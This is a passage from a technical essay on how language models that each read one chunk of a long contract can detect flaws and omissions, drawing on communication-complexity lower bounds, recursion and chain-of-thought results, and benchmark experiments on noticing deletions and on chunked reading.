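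*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the critic choose a subclaim at random instead. Suppose a defender claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so a critic who checks one at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If the defender lists only 50, a single error could reverse the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's rules, the defender loses immediately if the argument is too sensitive to single errors.

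The paper measures this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 for the 66 papers and 50 for the 50. If the argument has d levels, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least ρ^(−d), so about ρ^d repetitions are enough. No protocol can do better than order ρ^d if it uses only people's judgments and doesn't analyse how they reach them.

For the claim that none of the contract's 100 chunks contains a flaw, ρ is 100, because a flaw in any one of them would make the claim false. Grouping the chunks doesn't help, because with ten groups of ten, ρ is 10 at each of two levels, and 10² is again 100. For the claim that the contract is flawed, where chunk 37 is said to be the only chunk with a flaw, ρ is 1, because the claim can be false only if chunk 37 is clean.

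## Omissions and requirements the document does not state

A missing clause isn't in any chunk, so no reader can point to it. The omission is a flaw only if the contract should have included the clause. Whether short messages can reveal the omission therefore depends on where that requirement comes from.

| The contract should contain | Example of an omission | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| Every item on a checklist | The list includes arbitration, and no clause covers it | One per item |
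| Everything in another long text | A warranty from last year's draft has disappeared | Up to one per provision that could occur |
| Everything it refers to | Clause 14 refers to an Annex D that isn't there | Up to two per label |
| Everything the client needs | The client needs cover for loss in transit but has told nobody | No number is enough |

### A written checklist

Suppose the buyer's lawyer gives every reader the same checklist of r items. Each reader sends r bits, with a 1 for each item that occurs in its chunk, and the combiner takes the logical OR for each item. An item is missing exactly when all 100 of its bits are 0. The merged message still has r bits, so this works in any layout, and a 3,320-bit message can cover 3,320 items. If the parts of an item may be in different chunks, each part needs its own bit. For example, "if the contract allows subcontracting, it must require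 the buyer's approval" takes two bits, one for the permission and one for the approval.

If a clause occurs only once, only one reader sees it, and no other reader can catch the mistake if that reader overlooks it. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models from that year wrongly answered that a contract had no clause related to a question. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for two versions of GPT-4.1, but more than 30% for a small Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning first. These rates cover only cases where the contract did have a related clause.

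If the clause is missing, all 100 readers have to report its absence, and a single false "present" hides the omission. The chance of such an error grows with the number of readers, as it does for false alarms about flaws. In both cases, the remedy is to have readers name what they found and a second reader check it.

### An earlier draft

Suppose the standard is last year's draft, which is as long as the contract, and we want to check whether the contract omits any of the draft's provisions. It omits none exactly when the set of provisions in the draft and the set of provisions missing from the contract have no members in common. This is DISJOINTNESS again, so with 5,000 possible provisions an exact check can take 5,000 bits.

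In the examples of DISJOINTNESS so far, a reader who could look up one item in the earlier text needed hardly any summary. Lookups help much less with SETDIFF, which Schnabel and colleagues define as the problem of naming an item that is in a first list but not in a second, or reporting that there is none. Let k be the number of possible items and b the number of earlier items the later reader may look up. They prove that the summary must grow at least in proportion to k/b, provided b grows more slowly than k. A summary of k bits is always enough, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor when b is fixed.

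The difficulty depends on where the document is cut. If the cut is between the two versions, the later reader has the whole new version and can look up any old provision that isn't in it, so one lookup is enough. If the cut is in the middle of the new version, the later reader's part lacks many old provisions, but almost all of them may be in the new version before the cut. Looking up an old provision doesn't show whether that earlier text includes it.

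To turn this into a proof, Schnabel and colleagues fill the text before the cut with harmless provisions that occur in both versions, chosen so that the lookups return only these. They then vary which other provisions the old draft contains. This gives about 2^(k/8b) different beginnings. For any two of them, some continuation makes a provision missing with one but not the other, so each beginning needs its own summary. With one lookup and 5,000 possible provisions, the summary must be at least about 625 bits long.

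Omissions are far easier to find when comparing two drafts, because drafts usually follow much the same order. A program can line them up and list the differences, and readers then only have to judge whether a deleted passage has moved or been reworded.

### How well models notice deletions

Language models have been bad at this comparison even when both texts fit easily into their context windows. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy that lacked about 10% of its lines or numbers, and asked for the missing ones. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub, and the original and copy together averaged 5,000 tokens. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) repeated the test in two setups with different prompts and compared the results with the published scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach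 100 only if a model lists every missing line and no others.

| Model or test | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| The later test, in its two setups | 98.6 in both | 100 in both | 23.4 and 44.7 |

Additions were much easier to find than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. They suggest that the cause is attention, because a deleted line leaves no key for a query to match. As evidence, they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3 when they put a marker with the words "missing line" in every gap. But the marker also shows where the gaps are and how many there are,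 which would help any reader.

The low scores also depended on how the test was run. Over all examples combined, the two later setups scored 71.3 and 58.6 in an initial run and 96.1 and 91.6 in the final run. The top models on the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are all from 2025, so it doesn't show how well newer ones do.

A simple program could find every deletion in AbsenceBench, but no such program can check a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error and had models score each note against the transcript. Eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was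 an omission, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several judgments didn't fix this. The weakness may be particular to models, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Turning the transcript into a checklist helped. The model listed the facts the transcript establishes, typically 25 to 33 important ones, and then checked the note for each. With a separate check for each fact, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. With the whole procedure in one prompt, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both methods still missed most omissions, and they failed when another part of the note restated the deleted fact.

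### References to something that isn't there

Clause 14 refers to an Annex D, but no chunk contains one. To detect this, each reader can send two bits per annex letter, one for whether its chunk refers to that annex and one for whether the chunk contains it. The combiner ORs each bit across all readers and looks for a letter with a reference but no annex. With 26 letters, this takes 52 bits per reader.

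If annexes are supposed to be lettered consecutively and no letter occurs twice, the check needs even shorter summaries. Each reader sends only three five-bit numbers: the highest letter referred to in their chunk, the highest letter of any annex in it, and the number of annexes that begin there. If the contract contains Annexes A, B, C and E, there are four annexes but the highest letter is the fifth in the alphabet, so one must be missing. If the number of annexes matches the position of the highest annex letter and no reference goes beyond that letter, every annex referred to exists.

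Defined terms have no such order, so with 5,000 possible terms, checking that every term in use has a definition is the same containment problem as comparing two drafts. A program can avoid this problem by collecting the terms into a checklist before the readers start.

An annex may also exist without containing what it should. If clause 14 refers to Annex D for the payment dates but Annex D is about packaging, the labels match and the bits show no problem. To detect the mismatch, the reader of clause 14 has to report what Annex D should contain. A message has room for 20 such descriptions of ten tokens each.

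*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of altered contracts, includes a related kind of omission, in which essential language is removed from one section and the remaining text conflicts with obligations in another. Readers can look for that conflict instead of the missing language.

### A need that nobody wrote down

Suppose the contract has no clause on who bears the loss if the goods are destroyed in transit. Buyer A is insured against this and is content without the clause, but Buyer B is uninsured and needs the clause. Both give the readers the same 400,000 tokens and ask whether anything is missing.

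1. The messages depend only on the text, and the verdict depends only on the messages. The verdict is therefore a function of the text.
2. The text is the same for both buyers, so they get the same verdict.
3. The right verdict is "complete" for A and "incomplete" for B.
4. The readers are therefore wrong about one of them.

This argument holds however long the messages are. The lower bound for comparing two drafts stops mattering once a message can hold the whole list of provisions, but here even a single reader who knows the entire contract can't do better, because the missing information is about the buyers and the text doesn't contain it.

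Random choices don't help either. If the readers answer "complete" with probability p on this text, they are wrong about A with probability 1 − p and about B with probability p, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first three steps. One could object that readers use more than the text, or that clients with different needs rarely have identical contracts, and both objections are partly right.

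### Background knowledge

A good commercial lawyer would notice the missing clause without being asked, having learned from other contracts and clients that supply contracts usually have one. Suppose that a share q of all the clients who might bring this same text need the clause. The best strategy using the text alone is to give the answer that is right for most of them, which is wrong for a share min(q, 1 − q). If q is 0.95, reporting the clause as missing is right for 95% of clients and wrong for the 5% who, like A, don't need it.

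Knowing the genre improves the guess, because buyers of medical supplies have more needs in common than buyers in general. Much of this knowledge can be written down before anyone sees a particular contract. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) reports that language models often write termination clauses with no period for fixing a breach, insurance clauses with no minimum cover, and jurisdiction clauses with no venue. A lawyer could turn these findings into a checklist, and the readers could then send one bit per item.

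When several readers split a document, someone has to write down the list of items it should contain, even if every reader already knows them. The reader of chunk 37 may know that a supply contract should settle who bears a loss in transit. But that chunk would probably lack the clause even in a complete contract, since only one of the 100 chunks needs to contain it. The clause's absence becomes informative only when every reader reports on that same item.

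A list of requirements that a model doesn't write down also varies from one model to the next. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models satisfy requirements that a prompt doesn't state. The study used 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for format requirements but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as giving a warning when the weather calls for it. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, so current ones may do better.

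Updating a model could change its guesses without warning. One update of GPT-4o made it 14% less likely on average to mention customer support when the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang and colleagues also note that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because developers have different priorities. Their experiment tests whether models meet unwritten requirements in their own writing, which is easier to measure than whether they notice a gap in someone else's.

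Fox and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to grade how much each omission mattered. Two frontier models that graded the same details without instructions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66. The models and the details differed between the two comparisons, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase.

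A very good general checklist greatly reduces what the client has to tell the readers, but does not eliminate it. Suppose there are 100 optional clauses, and experience predicts with 95% accuracy whether a client needs each one, independently of the others. The checklist is then wrong about five clauses on average, and completely right for only 0.6% of clients (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). By the binary entropy formula, the remaining uncertainty is 100 × H(0.95) ≈ 29 bits, compared with 100 bits if experience predicted nothing.

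### Clues in the rest of the text

Clients with different needs also tend to sign different contracts. If Buyer B had no insurance, this might show in the price, the delivery terms or the liability clauses. In the extreme case, the text would always reveal the client's needs. A and B could then not have the same text, and the second step of the argument would fail.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured how much a contract reveals about a missing clause. They hid one clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and offered four possible outcomes. In the study, 465 laypeople chose the right outcome 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so nearly 60% of the time. Six language models averaged 88%.

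Two variations show that the models used both general expectations and the particular text. Given only a contract's title, they were still right 68% of the time. Leaving out the text didn't lower their accuracy on two of the three contracts, but on the third, an unusual agreement between a musician and an agency, accuracy fell almost to chance. When Arbel and Hoffman had the contracts rewritten to favour the other party but still scored the models against the original answers, accuracy fell to 60%.

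In a further test with 119 recent contracts, the models were right 87% of the time. A model sorted the hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal default, and accuracy was 93.6% for those that did and 59.8% for those that did not. Always assuming the default would have scored close to zero on the second group, so the text does contain evidence of unusual choices. But all six models failed on the same five contracts, in each of which the hidden clause reversed a convention. The text is therefore least reliable for clients with unusual needs, who have the most reason to ask whether something is missing.

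The experiment's task is also easier than finding an omission, because its readers knew that a clause was missing and where it belonged, and only had to supply it. Both parties had also agreed on the hidden clause. Arbel and Hoffman say their results reveal little about terms on which the parties disagreed. A clause that Buyer B needs and the supplier would have refused is such a term.

When the text does reveal a need, the readers can treat it as one more item on the checklist. If a recital in chunk 1 says that the buyer has no transit insurance, a rule from outside the contract, such as "an uninsured buyer needs a clause on loss in transit", turns this into a requirement.

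### When silence means "no"

Readers can sometimes draw a conclusion from what a document omits. If an airline's timetable shows no flight from Oslo to Turin on Sunday, passengers can conclude that there isn't one. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter described this kind of inference in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978) and called it the *closed-world assumption*. Under this assumption, a basic fact that doesn't follow from the database counts as false, whereas it would otherwise be unknown.

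Assuming that an unstated requirement doesn't exist is safe only where the source is complete. If a contract says "the following fees, and no others, are payable" and doesn't list a fee for pallets, the buyer owes none. Without the words "and no others", the fee might be in another annex or follow from trade custom. Because the list and those words may be in different chunks, each reader needs to report two bits per topic, whether its chunk states the fee and whether it declares the list complete. If both merged bits are 0, the right answer is that the contract doesn't settle the matter.

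Statements that leave a choice open cause a further problem. Suppose a clause says that the supplier or the carrier will insure the goods. Neither "the supplier will insure the goods" nor "the carrier will insure the goods" follows from the clause, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the clause.

A complete list of fees also shows only what the buyer owes. It doesn't show whether the contract *should* include a fee for pallets, because that depends on what the parties need.

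A combiner makes the same assumption about the messages when it treats anything they don't mention as absent from the contract. The assumption is justified for a checklist, where a 0 for arbitration means the reader looked for an arbitration clause and found none, but not for a prose summary, which isn't presented as complete.

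## What further rounds and rereading make possible

Most of the negative results so far arise because a reader has to send its message before it knows what matters elsewhere in the contract. Many of these results no longer apply if readers can answer follow-up questions, reread the text or look things up in earlier chunks.

### Following a chain of references

Suppose a user asks who insures the carrier that serves the warehouse for product 217. Chunk 60 lists a warehouse for each product, chunk 12 a carrier for each warehouse, and chunk 88 an insurer for each carrier. If every reader sends just one message, the readers of chunks 12 and 88 cannot determine which line to send, just like the reader of the table of delivery periods.

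With three rounds, a few words per round are enough. The combiner asks all 100 readers for the warehouse, and the reader of chunk 60 replies "Warehouse F". The combiner then asks which carrier serves Warehouse F, and finally who insures that carrier. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that a chain of k lookups takes on the order of k messages this way, if a question to all readers counts as one message. No protocol can use fewer than order k messages in the worst case, because each fact may be in a different chunk from the previous fact.

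Adding readers doesn't make the chain faster, since each lookup has to wait for the previous one. Each link also adds work, because all the readers search their chunks again in each round. Three rounds take 1.2 million tokens of reading.

### One round too few

*Pointer chasing* is the version of this problem for two people. Alice and Bob each have a table with n rows, and each row contains the number of a row in the other's table. They start at row 1 of Alice's table and must announce the number they reach after k steps. Suppose k = 4. Alice's row 1 contains 7, so she sends 7. Bob's row 7 contains 4, so he sends 4. Alice's row 4 contains 9, so she sends 9. Bob's row 9 contains 2, so he announces 2. In general, k messages of about log₂ n bits each are enough.

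*Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) proves that with one message fewer, Alice and Bob need at least n/8 bits if they must always be right. At five tokens per row, each half of the contract has room for a table of 32,000 rows. Following four steps through these tables takes 60 bits with four messages, but at least 4,000 bits with three.

Starting with the wrong person has a similar effect. If Bob has to speak first, he doesn't yet know which of his rows matters. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) lists Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson's lower bound for this case, which is of order n − k log n bits for k rounds without errors.

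Random choices help if the chain is long. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) cites a protocol by Nisan and Wigderson that saves one round and sends on the order of (n/k + k) log n bits. Alice and Bob start by exchanging a random selection of about one row in k. A path of k steps will probably pass through one of those rows, which lets them skip a round.

Using more than k rounds hardly helps. Fischer and colleagues prove that even with unlimited rounds, Alice and Bob need at least on the order of k log(n/k) bits. The step-by-step method uses close to that many when k is much smaller than n. A system that follows references should therefore continue until the chain ends instead of stopping after a fixed number of rounds.

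### Rounds and DISJOINTNESS

Checking the contract for excluded products takes order n bits of communication, regardless of the number of rounds. Extra rounds reduce the number of bits only when both sets are small. For sets with k members each, *The Round Complexity of Small Set Intersection* (2013) reports that one round takes order k log k bits and several rounds take order k, with a best possible rate of about 2.9 bits per member for large k.

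*On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) shows that about log\* k rounds are enough to reach order k, where log\* k is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from k, before the result is at most 1. For k = 5,000, the successive results are 12.3, 3.6, 1.9 and 0.9, so log\* k is 4.

### Nested clauses and reading backwards

For nested passages, the direction of a second reading matters more than the number of readings. A contract might contain a passage that begins "the following applies only to leased equipment" and ends "end of provisions for leased equipment". One such passage may contain another, but they must not partly overlap, just as brackets may be written ([]) but not ([)]. Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak (2009), in *Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, study how to check for correct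 nesting. The same problem arises with XML files, where tags mark the beginning and end of each part.

Counting the unmatched brackets was enough when there was only one type, but with two types a summary also has to preserve their order. An algorithm that reads the text once and never errs may then need memory proportional to the number of brackets. If the first half of a text only opens brackets and the second half only closes them, the brackets match only if the second half mirrors the first. Checking this is the EQUALITY problem, so one fingerprint is enough. But in most texts opening and closing brackets alternate, and a later bracket may close one from almost any earlier chunk.

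Magniez and colleagues therefore keep a stack of fingerprints, one for each block of √n brackets. In the contract, the chunks can serve as blocks:

1. A reader cancels all the pairs that match within its chunk, which leaves some closing brackets followed by some opening ones.
2. It matches the closing brackets against the top entry of the stack, which contains a fingerprint and the number of brackets still open. Each closing bracket lowers that number by one and changes the fingerprint. When the number reaches 0, the fingerprint must be 0 too, and the reader removes the entry.
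3. It adds one new entry for its own opening brackets.

A reader can update a fingerprint without seeing the earlier brackets because the fingerprint is a sum. The readers first agree on a prime p and a random number α. A round opening bracket at nesting depth h adds αʰ modulo p, a round closing bracket at the same depth subtracts αʰ, and square brackets add nothing. If a square bracket closes a round one, the term αʰ remains in the sum.

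Suppose the contract has up to 20,000 brackets, with at most 200 in any chunk. With a 24-bit prime and an 8-bit count, an entry takes 32 bits, so 99 entries take 3,168 bits and fit in one message. The chance of missing a mismatch is at most about 0.12%.

For n brackets, this method needs memory of order √n log n, and rereading in the same direction doesn't help much. *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (2010) proves that T forward readings need at least order √n/T bits. But if the second reading goes from the end to the beginning, order log² n bits are enough. The reader can then merge entries until the stack has only on the order of log n of them. Merging leaves some pairs unchecked, but Magniez and colleagues show that the backward reading checks every pair the forward reading missed. A chain of readers that checks nested passages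 should therefore go back from chunk 100 to chunk 1 instead of starting again at chunk 1.

This doesn't work for everything that a program with a stack can check. *Streaming algorithms for recognizing nearly well-parenthesized expressions* (2012) cites a proof that some such problems need order n/T bits of memory for T readings in any direction. For example, suppose the first half of the contract has one bit per product to show whether it is excluded, and the second half has one bit per product to show whether it is ordered, with the products in reverse. A program with a stack can easily compare the two lists, but checking that no excluded product is ordered is the DISJOINTNESS problem, which still needs a lot of memory when the contract is read in both directions.

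### Reading chunks in groups

A system can also give each reader a group of several chunks. The number of groups needed to cover every combination of chunks grows quickly with group size.

| Chunks per group | Number of groups | Tokens to read | A flaw that needs a group of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400,000 | A blank price |
| 2 | 4,950 | 39.6 million | Delivery periods of 30 and 45 days for the same goods |
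| 3 | 161,700 | 1.94 billion | Installation before testing, testing before payment, payment before installation |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 62.7 billion | Two names for one company that lead to two countries of registration |

If 100 events form a circle and each requirement is in a different chunk, only a reader with all 100 chunks can find the contradiction this way.

Larger blocks greatly reduce the reading needed to cover every combination of chunks. If the contract is divided into ten blocks of ten chunks, every pair of chunks lies within one of the 45 pairs of blocks, which take 3.6 million tokens to read. The 120 groups of three blocks cover every triple of chunks in 14.4 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the figure in the table. But each reader then has to read 80,000 or 120,000 tokens at once, and the contract may have been split because readers are less accurate on long texts.

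False alarms add up here too. If a check wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs, it raises about 50 false alarms on a contract whose 4,950 pairs are all consistent.

### Looking things up in the earlier text

To study how much lookups help, Schnabel and colleagues define a *bounded attention prefix oracle*, or BAPO. It has three parts, which work on a text cut into a prefix and a suffix:

- The *prefix oracle* reads the prefix and sends a bits, without knowing the suffix.
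- The *attention function* knows the suffix. It considers each token of the prefix separately, along with its position, and decides whether to select it.
- The *suffix oracle* gives the answer, using the suffix, the a bits and up to b of the selected tokens.

The answer must be right for every text and every cut. If the attention function selects more than b tokens, the answer must be right no matter which b of them the suffix oracle receives. The model is a simplified transformer in which later tokens can use either individual earlier tokens or results computed before the later tokens were known.

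In these terms, INDEX needs a = 0 and b = 1, while EQUALITY and DISJOINTNESS need a = 1 and b = 1. The one lookup finds, if there is one, a position where the two strings differ for EQUALITY or a product in both sets for DISJOINTNESS.

The prefix oracle's bit is for cuts that fall inside the second string. Suppose the exclusions and the orders each take 5,000 bits, one per product, and the cut comes after the first 3,000 order bits. The suffix oracle has no access to those 3,000 bits, so the prefix oracle compares them with the exclusions and reports whether they overlap.

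Lookups are much less useful when two earlier facts matter only in combination. Suppose the contract ends with a refund of $100. Checking whether an earlier payment was also $100 takes one lookup. Checking whether two earlier payments add up to $100 is harder, because a payment of $30 is relevant only if there is another of $70, and the attention function evaluates each payment separately. Schnabel and colleagues prove a lower bound for a version of this problem in which sums are taken modulo m. With n numbers and b lookups, the summary must grow at least in proportion to n/b, provided b grows more slowly than n.

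### Why long chains stay hard

Even with lookups, it is still hard to tell whether a chain of "before" requirements leads from one event to another, a problem known as graph *reachability*. Schnabel and colleagues build texts in which the lookups reveal nothing useful, as in their proof about comparing two drafts.

In this example, there are ten separate chains of 100 events each. They contain 990 requirements, in 99 layers of ten. Each layer consists of the requirements at the same place in each chain. The suffix names the first event of one chain and the last event of the same chain or another, so there are 100 possible questions. Each question allows five lookups.

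For each question, we fix up to five requirements that the attention function would select. These requirements, at most 500 in total, are the same in every version of the text, and the lookups may return nothing else. At least 490 requirements remain, so some layer has at least five of them. Rearranging the events that these five lead to gives 5! = 120 versions of the text. Any two versions give different answers to at least one of the 100 questions, but the lookups return the same requirements for both. The summary therefore needs 120 different values, which takes 7 bits. With more and longer chains, the number of bits grows without limit.

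In this model, the attention function must select all its lookups at once. Schnabel and colleagues also consider a fixed number of successive lookups, each of which can depend on the results of earlier ones. This is enough for some tasks with a fixed number of links, like the question about the insurer, but reachability remains hard because its chains can be arbitrarily long.

### Writing down intermediate steps

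Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called *chain of thought*. They can then look things up in these notes as well as in the text. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with such notes, a = 2 and b = 3 are enough for every *decidable* problem, meaning one that some computer program always answers correctly in finite time. The details of the scheme change with the maximum length of the text, but the bandwidth stays the same.

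Their scheme simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that has a finite number of internal states and changes one cell of a tape at a time. After each step, the model writes out the whole tape again. Only the symbols around the changed cell can differ from the previous version. To write the next symbol, the model looks up the symbol at the same place in the previous version, the symbol to its left, and the machine's state, whose position also shows where the machine was working. The model uses the two bits from the prefix oracle to determine which symbol the machine was reading.

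With this method, if the tape has 1,000 cells and the machine takes 10,000 steps, the model has to write about 10 million symbols. Other methods may need less writing, but *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) proves that with constant bandwidth, some problems always need long notes. Deciding whether a string of n bits has a majority of ones takes at least order n written tokens, and reachability with m requirements takes at least order m. The majority problem needs no notes if a message is wide enough to hold the count.

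### Recursion and running summaries

When a model's notes fill its context window, it can replace them with a summary and continue. It can also avoid filling the window by delegating parts of the task to copies of itself. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) compares the two methods. Its *recursive model* pauses when it reaches a subproblem and starts a copy that is given only that subproblem. The copy may start further copies. When a copy finishes, its answer goes into the paused context and its notes are discarded.

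The table shows which problems each method can solve if no single context may exceed order S tokens.

| Method | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One context that keeps growing | All that take order S computing steps, and none that take much more than S² |
| Running summary, or recursion to a fixed depth | Those that take order S memory |
| Recursion to any depth | Those that take up to 2^(O(S)) computing steps |

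A running summary must hold everything the model still needs, so a model that relies on one can't do more than a computer with the same memory. A recursive model stores its paused contexts outside the window, and there can be exponentially many of them. Yang and colleagues also prove that more elaborate ways of controlling the copies can't solve anything beyond the last row of the table. If S grows as a power of the input's length, the last two rows correspond to PSPACE and EXPTIME (the problems solvable in exponential time). Researchers widely believe these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

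Recursion can work with short contexts. Suppose we want to know the content of cell 500 of a Turing machine's tape after a million steps. It depends only on cells 499, 500 and 501 one step earlier, so a copy can ask three further copies about those. Each copy needs only a cell number and a step number in its context, not the whole tape. However, the number of calls triples with each step back. Twenty steps back, there are about 3.5 billion calls, although these and all the earlier calls cover only 441 different questions. Storing the answers would avoid most of this repetition, but it isn't part of the basic model.

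These results assume that S is at least as large as the input, so they concern the space a model needs for its work, not the space needed to hold the document. Yang and colleagues point out that a call still needs room for the parts of the input it reads. If the document is longer than the window, the copies therefore need a way to fetch passages. Stanford's slides *Recursive Language Models* describe a system that keeps the text outside the model, in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text and call copies of itself on parts of it.

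### More calls instead of longer messages

If readers can reread the text as often as necessary, short messages hardly restrict which properties of it they can compute, though they do limit how quickly readers can find an answer. For the 200-by-200 table of events, a single sequential reading needed a summary of 40,000 bits to detect every contradiction, but 800 bits are enough if the readers can go through the contract repeatedly.

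The summary has two bits for each of the 400 events. One records whether the event is still on the list, and the other records whether a remaining event must come before it. At the end of each reading, the last reader removes every event that doesn't have to come after a remaining event. If nothing can be removed while some events are still on the list, the requirements contain a cycle. Otherwise, the list gets shorter with each reading and is empty after at most 400 readings, or 160 million tokens.

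A method that Walter Savitch published in 1970 uses even less memory. To find out whether a chain of at most 512 requirements leads from A to B, the combiner tries each event M as a midpoint. It asks whether a chain of at most 256 requirements leads from A to M, and then whether another of at most 256 leads from M to B. After nine halvings, each question concerns a single requirement, which a reader can look up. The combiner has to remember only its current question at each of the nine levels, which takes 28 bits per level, or 252 bits in total.

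| Method | Bits to remember | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One sequential reading | At least 40,000 | 1 reading |
| Removing events step by step | 800 | 400 readings |
| Trying midpoints, for one pair of events | 252 | About 10²⁶ lookups |

Each additional call also adds a chance of error. With 100 readers, 400 readings take 40,000 calls. If each call goes wrong independently with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance that all are right is about 2%.

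## Experiments with language models that read in pieces

When a system that reads in chunks gives a wrong answer, either the messages left out something the answer depended on, or a model made a mistake with information it had. The communication bounds concern only missing information. A test score doesn't show which happened, so we have to compare it with what the messages could have contained.

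Early tests rarely measured how much information was lost when summaries were merged. In BooookScore (2023), Chang and colleagues had models summarise 100 recent books and scored coherence by counting the sentences free of errors such as a character who appears without introduction. Summaries merged in a tree were more coherent, while running summaries contained more detail. But a coherent summary can omit half the plot, so a coherence score is weak evidence of how much information the merges lost.

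### Six tasks, read whole and in chunks

Xu and colleagues write a system's score as the product of three ratios, one each for the task, the aggregator and the model. They define the loss from each as the negative logarithm of its ratio, so the three losses sum to the total loss. For example, ratios of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 give a score of 0.684 and losses of 0.105, 0.051 and 0.223, which total 0.379. The model accounts for more than half of this total, so improving it would help most.

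Calculating these losses for a real system would require the best possible messages and the best possible combiner, which nobody can observe. The experiments therefore varied the chunk size and compared the results with those of the same model reading the whole text at once. The texts were 128,000 tokens long, and the chunks ranged from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the results for two models, with the chunk size that worked best for each task.

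| Task (measure) | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, whole text | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key (accuracy) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find the Kth smallest or largest number (accuracy) | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions (F1) | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions (accuracy) | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
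| Summarise (ROUGE, word overlap with a reference) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name a masked character (accuracy) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Choosing the chunk size after seeing all the scores slightly favours chunking. In practice, a small trial can find a good size. For the open questions, testing each size on five documents was enough to find a size that gave the best score for all three models in the chunking tests.

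The number search is the easiest result to interpret. If each reader sends the K smallest numbers in its chunk, the combiner has everything it needs, as with the second-smallest number. So as long as K numbers fit into a message, any wrong answer comes from the instructions or a model. Chunking raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 11% to 55%, well above the 33% that the stronger GPT-4o reached on the whole list. But GPT-4o mini reached only 71% even on a list of 1,000 tokens. Chunking removed much of the harm done by length, but not the errors the model makes on short lists.

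The proof that chunking must do better on long enough texts assumes that a single model's loss grows faster than linearly, which these data can help check. If the loss grew linearly, doubling the length from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens would at most double it. In the key lookup, the loss grew about 20-fold for Llama and 3.4-fold for GPT-4o mini, while GPT-4o made no mistakes at either length. In the number search, it grew 2.6-fold for Llama, 2.2-fold for GPT-4o mini and 1.8-fold for GPT-4o. The two weaker models therefore met the condition over this range, but GPT-4o did not clearly meet it.

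On the number search and the multiple-choice questions, instructions from the planner model worked better than a fixed prompt that had each reader solve the problem for its own chunk. Xu and colleagues count this difference as aggregator loss, but some of it comes from the readers' messages, because the answer for one chunk may not contain the information the combiner needs.

The planner could also make things worse. In one example with four possible answers, it instructed each reader to concentrate on "one specific option" without identifying it. If all the readers concentrate on the same option, the combiner gets no evidence about the other three.

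### The masked character

In the masked-character task, the model has to infer the hidden name of one character in a dialogue script. Chunking didn't help, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the task depends too much on connections between chunks. But the two models also failed more than 80% of the time when they read the entire script, and they scored almost the same when they read it in chunks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that missing information caused the failures.

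The effect of chunk size is better evidence for their explanation. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with chunks of 64,000. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference at either size tested, so cuts between adjacent lines probably didn't cause the problem. The useful clues may well be far apart in the script.

That still doesn't prove that short messages can't work. The readers are given the question, so they could report who talks to the masked character, which names come up in those scenes and what the speakers reveal about their relationships. To test whether this is enough, someone who knows the whole script could write the best messages they can within the size limit, and a strong combiner could try to answer from them. If it succeeded, the original failures would have come from the models rather than the size limit.

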